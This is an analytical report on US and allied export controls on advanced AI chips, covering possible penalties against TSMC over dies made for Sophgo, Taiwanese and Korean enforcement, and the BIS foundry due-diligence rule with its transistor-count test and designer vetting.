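These differences matter for deterrence. Suppose a foundry earns a margin m on a forbidden order, and with probability p it later pays a penalty of k times the order's value. The order loses money on average only if

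p × k > m

TSMC's gross margin in 2024 was about 56%. At the maximum penalty (k = 2), a company that cared only about profit would refuse the order if it thought the chance of being caught was above 28%. At Bosch's rate (k = 0.5), it would keep a small gross profit even if it were certain to be caught. The calculation is crude, since a busy foundry could sell the same capacity to someone else, and TSMC appears to have been deceived anyway. But it suggests that fines deter reliably only when they are close to the maximum and officials catch a good share of violations.

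A billion dollars is also a small sum for TSMC, which had revenue of about $90 billion in 2024, or roughly $1 billion every four days.

### Whether the TSMC investigation has ended

*TSMC Could Face $1B or More Fine From US Investigation* (Cao, 2025) noted that it was unclear how or when the investigation might be resolved. Neither BIS nor TSMC appears to have announced a settlement, a charge or a closure since.

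The government generally has five years to bring a civil case, so it has until about 2029 for dies that TSMC shipped in 2024. It doesn't have to prove that TSMC meant to break the rules, so the company's apparent ignorance would be a reason to reduce the fine but not a full defence. Washington may also want to leave the case open because it has been negotiating with Taiwan over trade and investment, and an unresolved investigation gives TSMC a reason to keep cooperating. No official has given this explanation.

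### Losing access to American tools

The same law allows BIS to bar a foundry from receiving American goods, software and technology, a much worse penalty than a fine. ZTE, a Chinese maker of telecoms equipment, halted its main operations within weeks of such a ban in 2018. It then agreed to pay $1 billion, and to place another $400 million in escrow, to end the ban. Later that year BIS put the Chinese memory company Fujian Jinhua on the Entity List. American equipment makers withdrew their engineers, and Jinhua's plans for mass production stalled.

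A leading-edge foundry would be at least as vulnerable. Its machines need spare parts and regular visits from the manufacturers' engineers, and its customers use American software to design chips for its processes. In the December 2024 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security specified that export controls treat the keys that unlock or renew software as the software itself. A company under a ban could therefore lose the use of software it already had when the licences ran out.

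Washington is very unlikely to do this to TSMC, because Nvidia, Apple and AMD would lose their main manufacturer, and TSMC's managers surely know it. Smaller threats are more believable. In 2025 BIS withdrew the standing permissions that had let Samsung, SK Hynix and TSMC send American equipment to their own plants in China, and replaced them with annual licences for 2026. Officials can now withhold or narrow a licence for one plant without disrupting the world's supply of accelerators.

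The suppliers' behaviour in November 2026 suggests they take US rules seriously. According to The Straits Times' *TSMC tightens China AI chip curbs* (2026), TSMC ordered a halt to affected Chinese orders at 16 nm and below unless the customer had a US licence. It generally limited those customers to 28 nm and 40 nm processes, without HBM or advanced packaging. The Financial Times reported on the day the rule took effect that both TSMC and Samsung had suspended some shipments. The companies gave up real business, since some Chinese AI chip designers had still been using TSMC's 7 nm process until then.

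### A small agency with a worldwide rule

BIS has only several hundred employees to administer all US export controls, including those on chips. Its investigations are slow. Bosch's sales to Huawei ran from 2020 to 2024, and the penalty came in 2026. According to a joint statement by the Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026), Commerce opened an investigation in 2024 into Megaspeed, a Singaporean company suspected of diverting chips. It asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025 and inspected Megaspeed that June. The criminal investigation was still going on in November 2026.

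The departments also reported 17 defendants in six chip-smuggling investigations and an eighteen-fold increase in penalties compared with the Biden administration, but gave no totals. The increase can hardly be in total penalties, because Seagate alone agreed to pay $300 million in the Biden years, so the new total would have to be at least $5.4 billion.

BIS is short of investigators, which is one of the better reasons to place duties on foundries and packagers. It can keep in regular contact with a few dozen suppliers, but it could never watch every reseller in Southeast Asia. However, the agency then depends on what those suppliers notice and choose to report, and in TSMC's case it took an outside laboratory to find the dies.

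### What Taiwan punishes

Taiwanese prosecutors can search offices and question employees in Taiwan, which American officials can't do without their help. Until now, however, the prosecutors have had little law to apply. The Taipei Times' *Taiwan mulls curbs on AI chip exports to China* (2026), a Bloomberg report, says that Taiwan did not treat unauthorised exports of AI chips to China as a crime. In June 2025 Taiwan had put Huawei and SMIC on its own blacklist, so Taiwanese firms needed permission to deal with them, but the listing did not affect other Chinese customers.

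A server-smuggling case in March 2026 showed that Taiwan had no offence for shipping chips equivalent to the one for leaking chip technology. The three suspects faced only a fine under the Foreign Trade Act, the Taipei Times (2026) reported, and a campaigner complained that Taiwan had never listed China as a restricted destination for high-end chips. By contrast, in April a Taiwanese court sentenced an engineer to ten years in prison for stealing TSMC's data.

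Prosecutors got around this by charging suspects with falsifying documents. They made their first known detentions of alleged chip smugglers in May. In August they charged nine people, including one Nvidia employee and two from the server maker Super Micro, according to PBS's *Taiwan charges 9 over illegal AI server exports to China* (2026). The Korea Times (2026) reports that 74 servers had reached China, 50 of them through Indonesia and eight through Japan, and that officials had seized 56 more at the border. Prosecutors asked for up to five years in prison for seven of the accused. The charges depended on the false paperwork, so prosecutors might have had no criminal case if the same cargo had been declared honestly.

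The government began preparing a broader law in the same year. In June, the economy minister, Kung Ming-hsin, said that work on amendments had started but that several ministries had to agree (TechNews, *AI 晶片輸中管制加嚴，經長：已著手修法會盡快處理*, 2026). The government also updated its list of restricted foreign organisations that month (TechNews, *台灣強化高科技貨品出口管制，經濟部積極回應並更新實體清單*, 2026).

In October Kung confirmed that Taiwan would add AI servers and advanced chips to its control list, which would make it a crime to ship them to China without permission. The Taiwanese daily 自由時報's *台灣出手了！龔明鑫證實：AI晶片違規輸中恐負刑責* (2026) notes that he gave no starting date. Tom's Hardware's *Taiwan targets illicit AI server exports to China with five-year prison terms* gives the maximum penalty as five years in prison, a fine of about $92,500, or both.

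That fine is less than a ten-thousandth of what TSMC could owe in the United States over Sophgo. The deterrent would be the prison term, because it would apply to the sales managers and logistics staff who approve shipments. The plan would also cover all customers in China instead of only listed companies, so a company like Sophgo would need permission even if nobody suspected a link to Huawei.

None of this was in force by early December 2026. *Taiwan eyes US FDPR alignment to block AI transshipment* (Chuang, 2026) reports that the ministry planned to align its rules with the US foreign direct product rule under the US-Taiwan trade agreement. On 6 December the ministry was still studying the controls and discussing them with companies, according to *Taiwan says it is working with the US to stop AI servers* (Stan, 2026). It had also held 18 sessions during the year to remind businesses of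 Taiwanese and foreign export rules.

Taiwan has reasons to hesitate before restricting chip exports. In 2025 it restricted them to South Africa in a dispute over the location of its representative office there, but reversed the decision two days later. The foreign minister said afterwards Taiwan did not want to turn semiconductors into a weapon.

### What South Korea requires of Samsung and SK Hynix

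South Korea's Foreign Trade Act requires a permit to export goods on its list of strategic items, which largely follows lists agreed on by groups of countries. A separate law on industrial technology requires companies to notify the government, or get its approval, before transferring core semiconductor technology abroad. The law carries prison sentences, and its main purpose is to stop rivals from copying Korean memory processes.

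Neither law seems to contain an equivalent of the US controls on selling finished AI chips and HBM to China. Samsung and SK Hynix therefore follow these controls mainly because their factories use American technology, not because the South Korean government has ordered them to. US penalties can also reach Korean companies. Arnold & Porter's *BIS Announces $252.5 Million Settlement with Applied Materials over Alleged Unauthorized Reexports* (2026) notes that the settlement covered Applied Materials' Korean subsidiary as well as its American parent.

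This makes the arrangement for memory more fragile than the one Taiwan is planning. If Washington dropped its HBM controls in a deal with Beijing, South Korea would apparently have no controls of its own to replace them.

### Would suppliers abandon American technology?

Critics of US pressure argue that it gives foreign companies a reason to remove American technology from their factories. Each company that does so weakens the foreign direct product rule, so heavy use of the rule could eventually make it ineffective.

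Escaping the rule by removing American equipment looks very hard for TSMC, Samsung and SK Hynix. One essential American machine is enough to bring a plant's AI chips under the rule, so replacing nine-tenths of the American equipment would be very expensive and bring no legal benefit. The company would have to replace all of it, prove that the new machines could produce chips with as few defects, and find substitutes for the American software involved. It would also be risking its much larger business with American designers to win back Chinese orders.

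The objection is much stronger for China, where chipmakers can't count on getting American tools and the government pays for replacements. BIS replies that Chinese leaders had wanted an "independent and controllable" chip industry for decades before the controls. That is true, but the controls have probably still strengthened demand for Chinese equipment by removing the better alternative. The rule will probably keep its power over today's leading suppliers while a separate group of factories grows up outside it.

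### Chinese retaliation

Beijing can also punish the companies and governments that comply. In April 2026 China introduced rules to counter the effects of foreign sanctions, according to 商傳媒's *臺灣研擬收緊先進晶片出口管制 伺服器供應鏈啟動合規評估* (2026), a Taiwanese news report. A foundry could now break Chinese law by obeying American law. A researcher quoted in the report warned that Taiwanese engineers based in cities such as Shanghai could face enforcement or be unable to leave the country. Samsung, SK Hynix and TSMC are exposed to this risk because they all have plants in China.

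Chinese pressure has already changed US policy once. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2025) suspended a rule that extended controls to companies owned by listed organisations. The suspension was part of a truce in which China delayed new restrictions on rare earths, metals that many high-tech products need. The truce is due to expire on 10 January 2027.

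The November 2026 rule went ahead despite the truce, and China again warned of retaliation. It had also objected to Taiwan's planned controls. In *Taiwan region reportedly mulls new chip sales ban on Chinese mainland* (2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, a mainland expert predicted that the controls would turn Taiwan into a "hollowed-out island". That seems exaggerated, because Taiwan's exports have been shifting towards the United States and the controls would cover only the most powerful hardware. Still, the server maker Gigabyte has paused some orders for Southeast Asia, which provides 20–25% of its server business, while it waits for licences.

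China also has good reason to limit its response, because its manufacturers need the chips and other electronic components that make up more than 80% of what it buys from Taiwan. Action against TSMC's older processes or Korean memory would quickly hurt Chinese factories. Restricting rare earth exports works better for Beijing because it puts pressure on Washington, which can suspend the rules, instead of on suppliers that have little choice but to follow them.

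## The foundry due-diligence rule and its test of the chip

A foundry can apply US export rules to an AI accelerator only if it knows that the chip is an AI accelerator. Until 2025, foundries relied mostly on what customers told them, with some guidance from BIS on when to be suspicious. In October 2023, BIS added a warning sign called Red Flag 19 and told foundries to investigate any product with HBM and more than 50 billion transistors.

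By January 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security had concluded that chips with fewer than 50 billion transistors could also exceed the legal performance limits. Foundries had no guidance on whether to believe what a customer said about such a chip. The foundry due-diligence rule, which foundries had to follow from 31 January 2025, reversed the default by presuming that every advanced chip is a controlled accelerator.

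### Which chips the rule covers

The rule covers logic chips, which process data instead of storing it, if the foundry makes them at the 16/14 nm node or below, or if they have non-planar transistors, in which the part that carries current stands up from the silicon surface instead of lying flat in it. Most foundries adopted such transistors at 16 or 14 nm, but Intel did so at 22 nm, so the second condition covers some chips that the first doesn't. Together the conditions cover phone processors, network switches and many car chips as well as accelerators.

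When a foundry or packager wants to ship one of these chips, it must presume that the chip belongs to category 3A090.a and is for data centres. The category itself depends on performance, which the regulations measure as total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the theoretical maximum number of multiply-accumulate steps, in trillions, that the chip can perform per second. In each step, the chip multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a third. These steps make up most of the arithmetic in a neural network. The formula includes a 2 because datasheets count each step as two operations. Bit length is the number of bits used to represent each number. A chip whose datasheet lists 300 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers therefore has a TPP of 300 × 16 = 4,800.

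A chip is in 3A090.a if its TPP is at least 4,800, or if its TPP is at least 1,600 and its performance density (TPP divided by die area in square millimetres) is at least 5.92. The density condition covers small, efficient chips that a buyer could use in large numbers.

Chips with a TPP below 4,800 are normally exempt if nobody designed or marketed them for data centres. Without the presumption about data centres, a customer could easily claim this exemption by telling the foundry that its chip was for gaming computers.

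Only foundries and packagers have to make these presumptions, which don't apply to finished computers and circuit boards in certain other export categories. BIS expected the rule to matter mainly early in the supply chain, when a foundry sends a chip to its designer or to a packager.

### Three ways to overcome the presumption

The simplest way for a foundry to establish that a chip is outside 3A090.a is to rely on the designer's datasheet, or a similar statement of the chip's TPP and performance density. The foundry can do this only if BIS has approved the designer or the designer qualifies as authorized. Nvidia is approved, so a foundry can accept its datasheets for chips outside the category, but Nvidia's top accelerators remain controlled because an accurate datasheet would show that they fall within it.

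A foundry can also rely on its own knowledge if it packages the die itself outside Macau and countries under a US arms embargo, which include China. It must attest that the finished package has fewer than 30 billion transistors. The limit is higher from 2027 for some packages without HBM.

Otherwise, an approved OSAT can package the chip and make the same attestation, with the same limits. A statement from any other packager, or from a designer without approved or authorized status, is not enough.

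If none of these routes works, the foundry must treat the chip as a 3A090.a accelerator, even if it believes the chip is harmless.

The rule is carelessly drafted in places, which matters to companies that face large fines over its exact meaning. According to the preamble to the January rule, when no approved designer has vouched for a chip, the presumption applies to packages with a transistor count "exceeding" the limit. The matching paragraph in the corrected regulation, which the Bureau of Industry and Security published in February 2025, has "below" instead. Read literally, that paragraph covers only the smaller chips. The error probably makes little practical difference because the opening sentence of the same note already covers every advanced logic chip, whatever its size.

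### How to count the transistors

The foundry and packager have to work out the "aggregated approximated transistor count", which is the sum of the approximate counts for all the advanced logic dies in the final package:

N = Σ dᵢ × Aᵢ

Here Aᵢ is the area of die i in square millimetres, and dᵢ is the number of transistors its process node can fit into one square millimetre. The sum includes only logic dies that are made at 16/14 nm or below or have non-planar transistors. It excludes the memory dies in an HBM stack and older 28 nm logic dies with planar transistors.

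This method usually overestimates the transistor count, because real chips have wiring, input and output circuits, and other areas that are less dense than the process allows. BIS accepts that the result may be "significantly higher than the true transistor count", but reasons that a chip that passes even on this estimate is safely below the limit. For borderline cases, the foundry or packager may instead use standard design-checking software to estimate the count from the layout file.

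The limit depends on whether the package contains HBM and on when the company ships it.

| Year of shipment | Limit with HBM | Limit without HBM |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 and 2026 | 30 billion | 30 billion |
| 2027 | 30 billion | 35 billion |
| 2028 | 30 billion | no higher figure given |
| 2029 onwards | 30 billion | 40 billion |

The higher limits make sense because ordinary processors gain transistors with each generation, and almost none of them use HBM. The missing figure for 2028 looks like an oversight. If the rule is read literally, a package with 33 billion transistors and no HBM would pass in 2027, fail in 2028 and pass again in 2029.

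The transistor count covers the whole package to stop customers from splitting a large chip into small dies. If the limit applied to each die separately, four dies with 25 billion transistors each would pass, and a packager could join them into an accelerator with 100 billion. The foundry must therefore know how many dies will go into the finished product before it can treat any of them as below the limit. If neither the foundry nor an approved OSAT can confirm the number, the presumption still applies.

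### Three chips put through the calculation

The transistor densities in these examples are outside analysts' estimates of the maximum for each process. A foundry would use its own figures.

Huawei's Ascend 910B has a compute die of 665.61 mm², and TSMC's 7 nm process can fit about 91 million transistors into a square millimetre. At that density, the die would hold about 60.6 billion transistors, twice the limit. The true count is probably lower because Huawei used a version of the process that favours speed over density. Nvidia's A100, also made on TSMC's 7 nm process, has 54.2 billion transistors on 826 mm², or about 66 million per square millimetre. At the A100's density, the 910B die would hold about 44 billion, which is still well over the limit.

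The Chinese phone maker Xiaomi introduced a phone processor in 2025, the XRING O1, that TSMC makes at 3 nm. Its die is 109 mm², and an estimated density of 216 million gives 23.5 billion transistors. Xiaomi's own figure is 19 billion. A Chinese company can't be an approved or authorized designer, but under the January 2025 rule Xiaomi didn't need to be one. TSMC or an approved OSAT could package the chip and attest that it was below the limit. (BIS narrowed these routes in November 2026.)

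AMD's second-generation EPYC server processor, from 2019, has up to eight 7 nm dies of about 74 mm² each and a 14 nm die of 416 mm² that handles input and output. Each 7 nm die has about 3.9 billion transistors, fewer than a modern phone processor.

| Chip | Calculation | Approximate count | Designer's own or likely count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 910B | 665.61 × 91 million | 60.6 billion | about 44 billion at the A100's density |
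| XRING O1 | 109 × 216 million | 23.5 billion | 19 billion |
| EPYC, eight small dies | (8 × 74 × 91 million) + (416 × 30 million) | 66.4 billion | 39.5 billion |

AMD is an approved designer, so a foundry can accept its datasheet for the EPYC. An unvetted company with an identical design would fail the transistor test today. It would pass from 2029, when the limit for packages without HBM rises to 40 billion transistors, but only if the packager counted them from the layout files. An estimate based on area and density would still put it far over the limit.

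### Whether the rule would have caught Sophgo's order

The rule would probably have stopped the 910B dies that TSMC made for Sophgo. Sophgo was a Chinese company, so its statement about the chip would not have counted. The dies seem to have left TSMC before packaging, in which case TSMC couldn't have attested to them as the packager. The only remaining option was an attestation from an approved OSAT, which couldn't honestly have said that a die with 44 to 61 billion transistors had fewer than 30 billion. TSMC would therefore have needed a licence, which BIS would almost certainly have refused.

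Red Flag 19 might well not have covered the same order. At the A100's density, the die would have fewer than the 50 billion transistors the flag required, and the flag also required HBM, which TSMC apparently never saw. This is a good argument for the 2025 rule. TSMC already needed a licence to send such a powerful chip to a Chinese customer, but under the new rule it could no longer assume that the chip was too weak to need one.

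The conclusion depends on the transistor density of Huawei's die. The die has fewer than 30 billion transistors if the average density is under about 45 million per square millimetre, and some accelerators may be that sparse. Google reported 22 billion transistors for its fourth-generation TPU, on a 7 nm die of less than 600 mm², which implies at least 37 million per square millimetre. At 37 million, Huawei's die would have had only about 24 billion. An approved OSAT counting from the layout could then have cleared the single-die 910B, but not the 910C, which contains two of the dies. The A100 is probably a better comparison than the TPU, but Huawei's transistor count doesn't appear to be public.

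Sophgo would also have had to place the order openly as a Chinese company. If it had hidden its ownership behind a company headquartered in Taiwan, and that company had agreed to supply the required information, a foundry could have taken the company for an authorized designer. The foundry could then have accepted a false datasheet without anyone having to count transistors. The transistor test therefore works best against customers that disclose who they are but misrepresent their chips. In an April 2026 investigation, the House Select Committee on China found that Chinese firms were evading foundry due diligence through shell companies.

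### Transistor count as a measure of AI performance

BIS chose the process node and the transistor count because a foundry can check the node itself and the count with the packager. But a foundry can tell little from the count about what the designer used the transistors for. An accelerator uses many of them for multiplication, while a server processor uses more of them to run varied programs and keep data nearby on the chip.

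| Chip | Transistors | TPP | TPP per billion transistors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google TPU, fourth generation | 22 billion | 4,400 | 200 |
| Nvidia A100 | 54.2 billion | 4,992 | 92 |
| AMD EPYC, second generation | 39.5 billion | about 150 | about 4 |

The EPYC is a clear false alarm. Its transistor count exceeds the limit, but its 64 cores can perform only about 4.6 trillion operations per second on 32-bit numbers. Its TPP is therefore less than a tenth of 1,600, the lowest figure that could bring it into 3A090.a.

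Google's TPU shows that the test can also miss a real accelerator. Its TPP of 4,400 is below 4,800, but its die is smaller than 600 mm², so its performance density is at least 7.3, which puts it in 3A090.a. If an unvetted designer ordered the same chip, an approved OSAT could truthfully attest that it has 22 billion transistors, and the presumption would no longer apply. The chip would still be in 3A090.a, since the attestation doesn't change the performance limits, but the foundry would have official grounds for believing that it wasn't.

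This undermines the Bureau of Industry and Security's claim that a package below the limit is "very unlikely" to be an advanced AI chip. Google put this TPU into service in 2020, before the controls existed, so it wasn't trying to stay under any threshold. A designer who was trying could probably get more performance from a package below the limit, especially on a newer process where each transistor can switch faster.

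Lowering the limit to 20 billion transistors for all packages would catch the TPU, but it would leave Xiaomi's phone processor with room to grow by only one billion transistors. A lower limit only for packages with HBM looks more promising, since the TPU has HBM and phone processors don't. The current rule uses the HBM condition only to raise the limit for packages without it, starting in 2027.

False alarms mainly inconvenience new designers. An established company can get approval once and then use its own datasheets for every product, while a start-up with an ambitious but harmless chip may need a licence before it can receive its first samples.

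### The industry association's objections

The Semiconductor Industry Association (2025), whose members account for more than 99% of the US chip industry by revenue, sent BIS its comments on the foundry rule in March 2025. It accepted that export controls are necessary for national security, and objected mainly to how many harmless chips the rule covers.

The association's broadest request was to exempt chips with fewer than 10 billion transistors, which it considered unlikely to be useful for training AI. This would spare foundries paperwork on many small products. But a small die can be one piece of a large chip, as in the EPYC. The association anticipated part of this problem and offered to exclude from the exemption chips with HBM or an equivalent, such as direct connections between dies. With that restriction the exemption seems reasonable, but someone would still have to check that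 a die had no such connections.

The association also wanted to exempt multi-project wafers, on which several customers share the cost of making prototypes. A foundry typically makes a few hundred dies of each design this way. If BIS insisted on some control, the association suggested a limit of 600 bare dies or 10 wafers per production run for each end user. Six hundred dies is far fewer than the 2 million or more that Huawei reportedly obtained, but a front company could use them to test a design before ordering it in quantity elsewhere. A foundry would therefore still want to know who the customer was.

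A narrower request was to exempt the chips that foundries make to test their own processes. A foundry may send these to an OSAT for packaging and then take them back. They never belong to an outside customer, so BIS would seem to lose nothing by exempting them.

The most awkward problem was timing. When an unvetted designer uses an approved OSAT, the foundry needs the OSAT's attestation about the final package before it can ship the wafers, but that package doesn't exist yet. The association argued that the OSAT could attest only to a plan, and it asked BIS to drop the requirement for shipments to approved OSATs. Dropping it would go too far, because the foundry's best chance to stop a suspicious order is before the dies leave. BIS could instead accept a statement about the planned package at the start and require a second one once the chips are finished.

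The association also asked BIS to exclude "dummy" transistors from the count. These don't compute anything, but designers add them so that the chip's layers come out evenly during etching and polishing. The regulation requires companies that count from the layout file to include "both active and passive" transistors, but it doesn't explain whether dummies are passive. This won't matter for most chips, but one with 29 billion transistors excluding dummies could fail the test if dummies are counted.

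Other comments were about who may attest. The association wanted wholly owned subsidiaries of approved US companies to share their parents' status wherever they were. If BIS wouldn't approve every subsidiary of an approved OSAT, the association asked it to accept a parent's attestation for packaging plants in arms-embargoed countries. BIS would have good reason to refuse this, since a foundry's own attestation doesn't count when it packages a chip in China. But the association was right that a company that only tests chips is badly placed to vouch for how many transistors they contain.

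BIS had expected the burden to be light. It predicted 375 extra licence applications a year, along with 1,704 submissions connected with two licence exceptions. It estimated that those submissions would take 385 hours in total, or less than 14 minutes each. That may be enough time to fill in a form, but it leaves little time to investigate an unfamiliar customer or its chip.

### What BIS changed, and the doubt over enforcement

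The February 2025 correction came before the association's comments and mainly fixed an error in the licence table. As first published, the table appeared to leave 3A090.a, the most important category, out of the worldwide licence requirement meant to cover it. BIS reversed the wording and confirmed that, from 31 January, chips under the presumption needed a licence for every destination.

That worldwide requirement came from the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Trump administration said in May 2025 it wouldn't enforce. The presumption determines a chip's category, but whether a chip in that category needs a licence depends on other parts of the regulations. Foundries could therefore question whether they still had to do anything before shipping a presumed accelerator to an unvetted designer in, say, Malaysia.

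Tom's Hardware's *US lawmaker wants gov't to enforce regulation* (2026) described the May announcement as a decision not to enforce the foundry rule. Alper reported for Reuters that the announcement concerned a different chip rule, which the foundry rule refers to, and left enforcement of the foundry rule uncertain.

More than a year later, members of Congress warned in a letter of 17 July to Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary in charge of BIS, that the loophole "remains open today" (Senate Banking Committee, 2026). The letter acknowledged Kessler's testimony that a manufacturer supplying advanced AI chips to a Chinese front company would be breaking the rules. That is correct, but the presumption exists for cases in which the manufacturer doesn't know it is dealing with one.

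In August, the House Select Committee on China announced that its chairman, John Moolenaar, had asked BIS to make clear that the foundry rule remained in effect (*Moolenaar*, 2026). His letter linked the uncertainty about the rule to unpackaged dies, the form in which Huawei seems to have obtained its dies through Sophgo. He also asked for a briefing by 31 August on whether BIS had found any diversion caused by companies not following the rule. BIS doesn't appear to have published an answer.

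The Bureau of Industry and Security's November 2026 rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), formally removed the worldwide licence requirement but still requires foundries to presume that an unvetted designer's advanced chip is an accelerator. Whether the foundry needs a licence depends on the destination and on who owns the customer.

In its summary of the changes, BIS mentions none of the exemptions that the industry association had requested. The association can request them again in comments, which BIS is accepting until 19 January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster.

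## Checking who owns the designer

A foundry that accepts a designer's datasheet is trusting the designer to tell the truth, so BIS had to decide which designers to trust. It sorts them by where they are based, who owns them and whether US officials have vetted them. This sorting has mattered more since 19 November 2026, when Chinese-owned designers and designers in several other countries lost the option of having a foundry or packager clear their chips by counting transistors.

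### Getting onto the approved list

A designer that wants approval sends the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) a request listing all its names, addresses, owners, subsidiaries and joint ventures, and any ties to governments or armed forces. The designer also describes the advanced chips it expects to design, including their performance, and agrees to let US officials inspect its premises. The End-user Review Committee, made up of several US agencies, then decides. Under the January 2025 BIS rule, the committee considers the company's record on export controls, its ability to prevent diversion, its business relationships and the export controls of its home country.

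Approved companies must report changes of ownership, and the committee can suspend or revoke their status. A refusal doesn't create any new licence requirement, and the company can apply again.

A company can't apply, whatever its record, if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in Macau or in Country Group D:5, the US list of arms-embargoed countries, which includes China. BIS reasons that such companies could face "significant pressure to provide inaccurate information" to foundries.

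Of the 33 companies on the first list, only seven are headquartered outside the United States: Infineon, MediaTek, Mitsubishi, Nokia, NXP, Realtek and Sony. The list left out Samsung, which designs its own phone processors, and Alchip, the Taiwanese firm that helps Amazon with Trainium. Cerebras was one of very few young companies on it. One factor in choosing companies for the list was a long history of buying advanced chips, which start-ups lack.

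### Authorized status and the December deadline

BIS created authorized status so that foundries could keep serving companies it had not yet vetted. To qualify, a designer must have its headquarters in Taiwan or in Country Group A:1 or A:5, which together include most members of the main export-control agreements and close US partners such as Japan, South Korea and Germany. Neither the designer nor its ultimate parent can be located in Macau or a D:5 country. The designer must also agree to give the foundry the information the foundry reports to BIS. Customers from the eligible places account for the vast majority of foundries' revenue, according to BIS, so most orders could continue without a licence.

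The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) meant the arrangement to be temporary. From 13 April 2026, a designer would have kept authorized status only if it had applied for full approval, and then only for 180 days after applying. Six days before that date, BIS moved the deadline to 31 December 2026. According to its *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026), companies needed more time to apply and BIS needed more time to process the applications. BIS expected the extension to bring 75 more requests and 20 more approved designers. It announced no further extension in its summary of the November rule.

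The regulation and BIS's summary of the extension differ on when the 180 days start. Under the regulation, they run from the day a company applies. A company that applied in May 2026 would have used them up by the end of the year, while one that applies on 31 December would keep its status until 29 June 2027. That would put companies that applied early at a disadvantage. In the summary, the 180 days start after 31 December, which is more sensible and probably what BIS intended.

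A bigger weakness is that a designer can hold authorized status before BIS finishes its review. A front company in Taiwan could submit a plausible application, and a foundry would then be allowed to accept its datasheets for up to six months. Making an advanced wafer takes roughly three months, so the company could receive a sizeable order before BIS had checked its owners. During that time, the foundry's own checks would be the main safeguard.

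### The vetting form

For each authorized designer, the foundry has to complete a form with 21 yes-or-no questions. Any "yes" is a warning sign that the foundry must resolve before going ahead.

Some questions on the form are meant to establish whether the company is real. They cover whether it lacks a website, has a phone number with the wrong country code, or gives an address that is invalid or shared with a military facility, and whether public records contradict what it says about its size. Others cover whether its name, address or senior staff match an entry on US government screening lists, and whether any parent, subsidiary or ultimate beneficial owner has its headquarters in Macau or a D:5 country. The rest are about whether the quantity ordered suits a company of this size, whether the customer is overpaying, and whether payments come from a country that has nothing to do with the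 deal.

A front company could pass the basic questions cheaply by renting an office, registering a domain name and getting a local phone number. It would have more trouble explaining how it could pay for millions of dollars of wafers, because a small company would need someone else's money. But the real buyer could invest that money in the front company beforehand, so the payments would come from the expected bank account in the expected country.

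Sophgo is a useful test case for the form, even though a Chinese company could never have qualified as authorized. Most questions about its legitimacy would have revealed no problem, because it was a real company and not yet on the Entity List. The questions about quantity and intended use should have made TSMC hesitate.

Honest companies will also have to answer "yes" to some questions. For example, many Taiwanese designers have a subsidiary in mainland China, and that alone requires an explanation. A foundry that treats such answers as routine could overlook the few that aren't routine.

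### What BIS learns from the quarterly reports

Foundries attach the completed forms to their quarterly reports to BIS on authorized designers. The quarters end in January, April, July and October, and each report is due about a month later.

These reports arrive too late to stop most shipments. If a foundry ships a die on 1 November, BIS may not hear about it until the end of February, 17 weeks later. Epoch AI estimates that the finished accelerator ships about 16 weeks after the foundry makes the die. The reports are more useful for spotting a customer whose orders keep growing, or one that buys from two foundries at once, which neither foundry could see alone.

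It is also unclear which chips foundries must report. The regulation covers chips that are in category 3A090.a (the most powerful AI chips) or that the foundry must presume to be in it. An authorized designer can overcome that presumption with a datasheet, so a foundry could argue that it no longer has to report the chip. On that reading, a front company that lied about its chip's performance would also keep the chip out of BIS's records. BIS probably intended foundries to report these chips, because elsewhere in the rule it treats reporting as a condition of having a datasheet accepted, but it should say so explicitly.

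### Ordering through a company elsewhere

A Chinese company could openly order chips through a subsidiary in Singapore. Since 2023 the rules had required a licence if the ultimate parent was Chinese, so using a subsidiary didn't help if the chip was acknowledged to be a powerful accelerator. But the foundry or an approved packager could still clear a smaller chip by counting its transistors, whoever owned the designer. According to the South Korean trade daily ETNews, BIS wanted to stop Chinese investors from setting up disguised companies in Southeast Asia and splitting AI chips into designs below the limit for Korean and Taiwanese foundries to make.

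For about a year after the May 2025 announcement on the AI Diffusion Rule, it was doubtful whether US officials would enforce even the licence requirement for Chinese-owned companies abroad. According to NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms*, the Commerce Department then issued guidance saying it would enforce licence requirements for advanced chips going to companies headquartered in China, wherever they were located. The guidance did not require data centres that already had such chips to stop using them.

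Members of Congress wanted more, and pressed BIS over the foundry rule in their letters of July and August 2026. John Moolenaar, who wrote the August letter, called the November rule "an important step" on the day BIS released it, in the Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026). His statement was about chips in general and didn't mention foundries.

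Ownership is harder to check when an order comes through a design-service company. These firms turn a client's plans into a finished layout and often place the order with the foundry themselves. If a Taiwanese firm does this for a Chinese client, it is unclear which of them is the designer. BIS defined five new terms in the January 2025 rule, but "designer" wasn't one of them. If the foundry treats the Taiwanese firm as the designer, the order could qualify for authorized status with no Chinese company in the ownership chain. The vetting form includes questions about other parties to the transaction, so the client should appear on it, but only if the service company names it.

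### Companies owned by listed companies

The Entity List has a similar gap. Huawei and Sophgo are on it, but for years their legally separate subsidiaries weren't automatically covered. In September 2025 BIS issued the affiliates rule, which extended the restrictions to any company at least half owned by listed companies. Under that rule, Sophgo could not have avoided its listing by opening a new subsidiary in another country.

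BIS suspended the rule on 10 November 2025 as part of the trade truce with China. According to PRIA's *One-Year Halt on Tighter Export Rules for Watchlisted Firms*, BIS scheduled the rule to return on 10 November 2026 and estimated that the suspension would mean 245 fewer licence applications. It is unclear whether the rule returned then, because the truce is now due to run until 10 January 2027.

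For advanced chips, whether the affiliates rule is in force matters less than it would have a year ago. A wholly owned foreign subsidiary of Sophgo has a Chinese ultimate parent, so under the November rule it can't use the transistor count either way. The affiliates rule would still help with a joint venture in which a listed Chinese company holds exactly half and a Japanese or Taiwanese partner holds the rest, since the ultimate parent may be hard to identify. It would also cover many goods besides advanced logic chips.

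### The rule in force since 19 November 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) left the presumption in place but changed who can overcome it. In its summary, BIS describes the affected designers as those "located in destinations which face a license requirement" for advanced AI chips. Morrison Foerster says that where the designer's ultimate parent is headquartered also counts.

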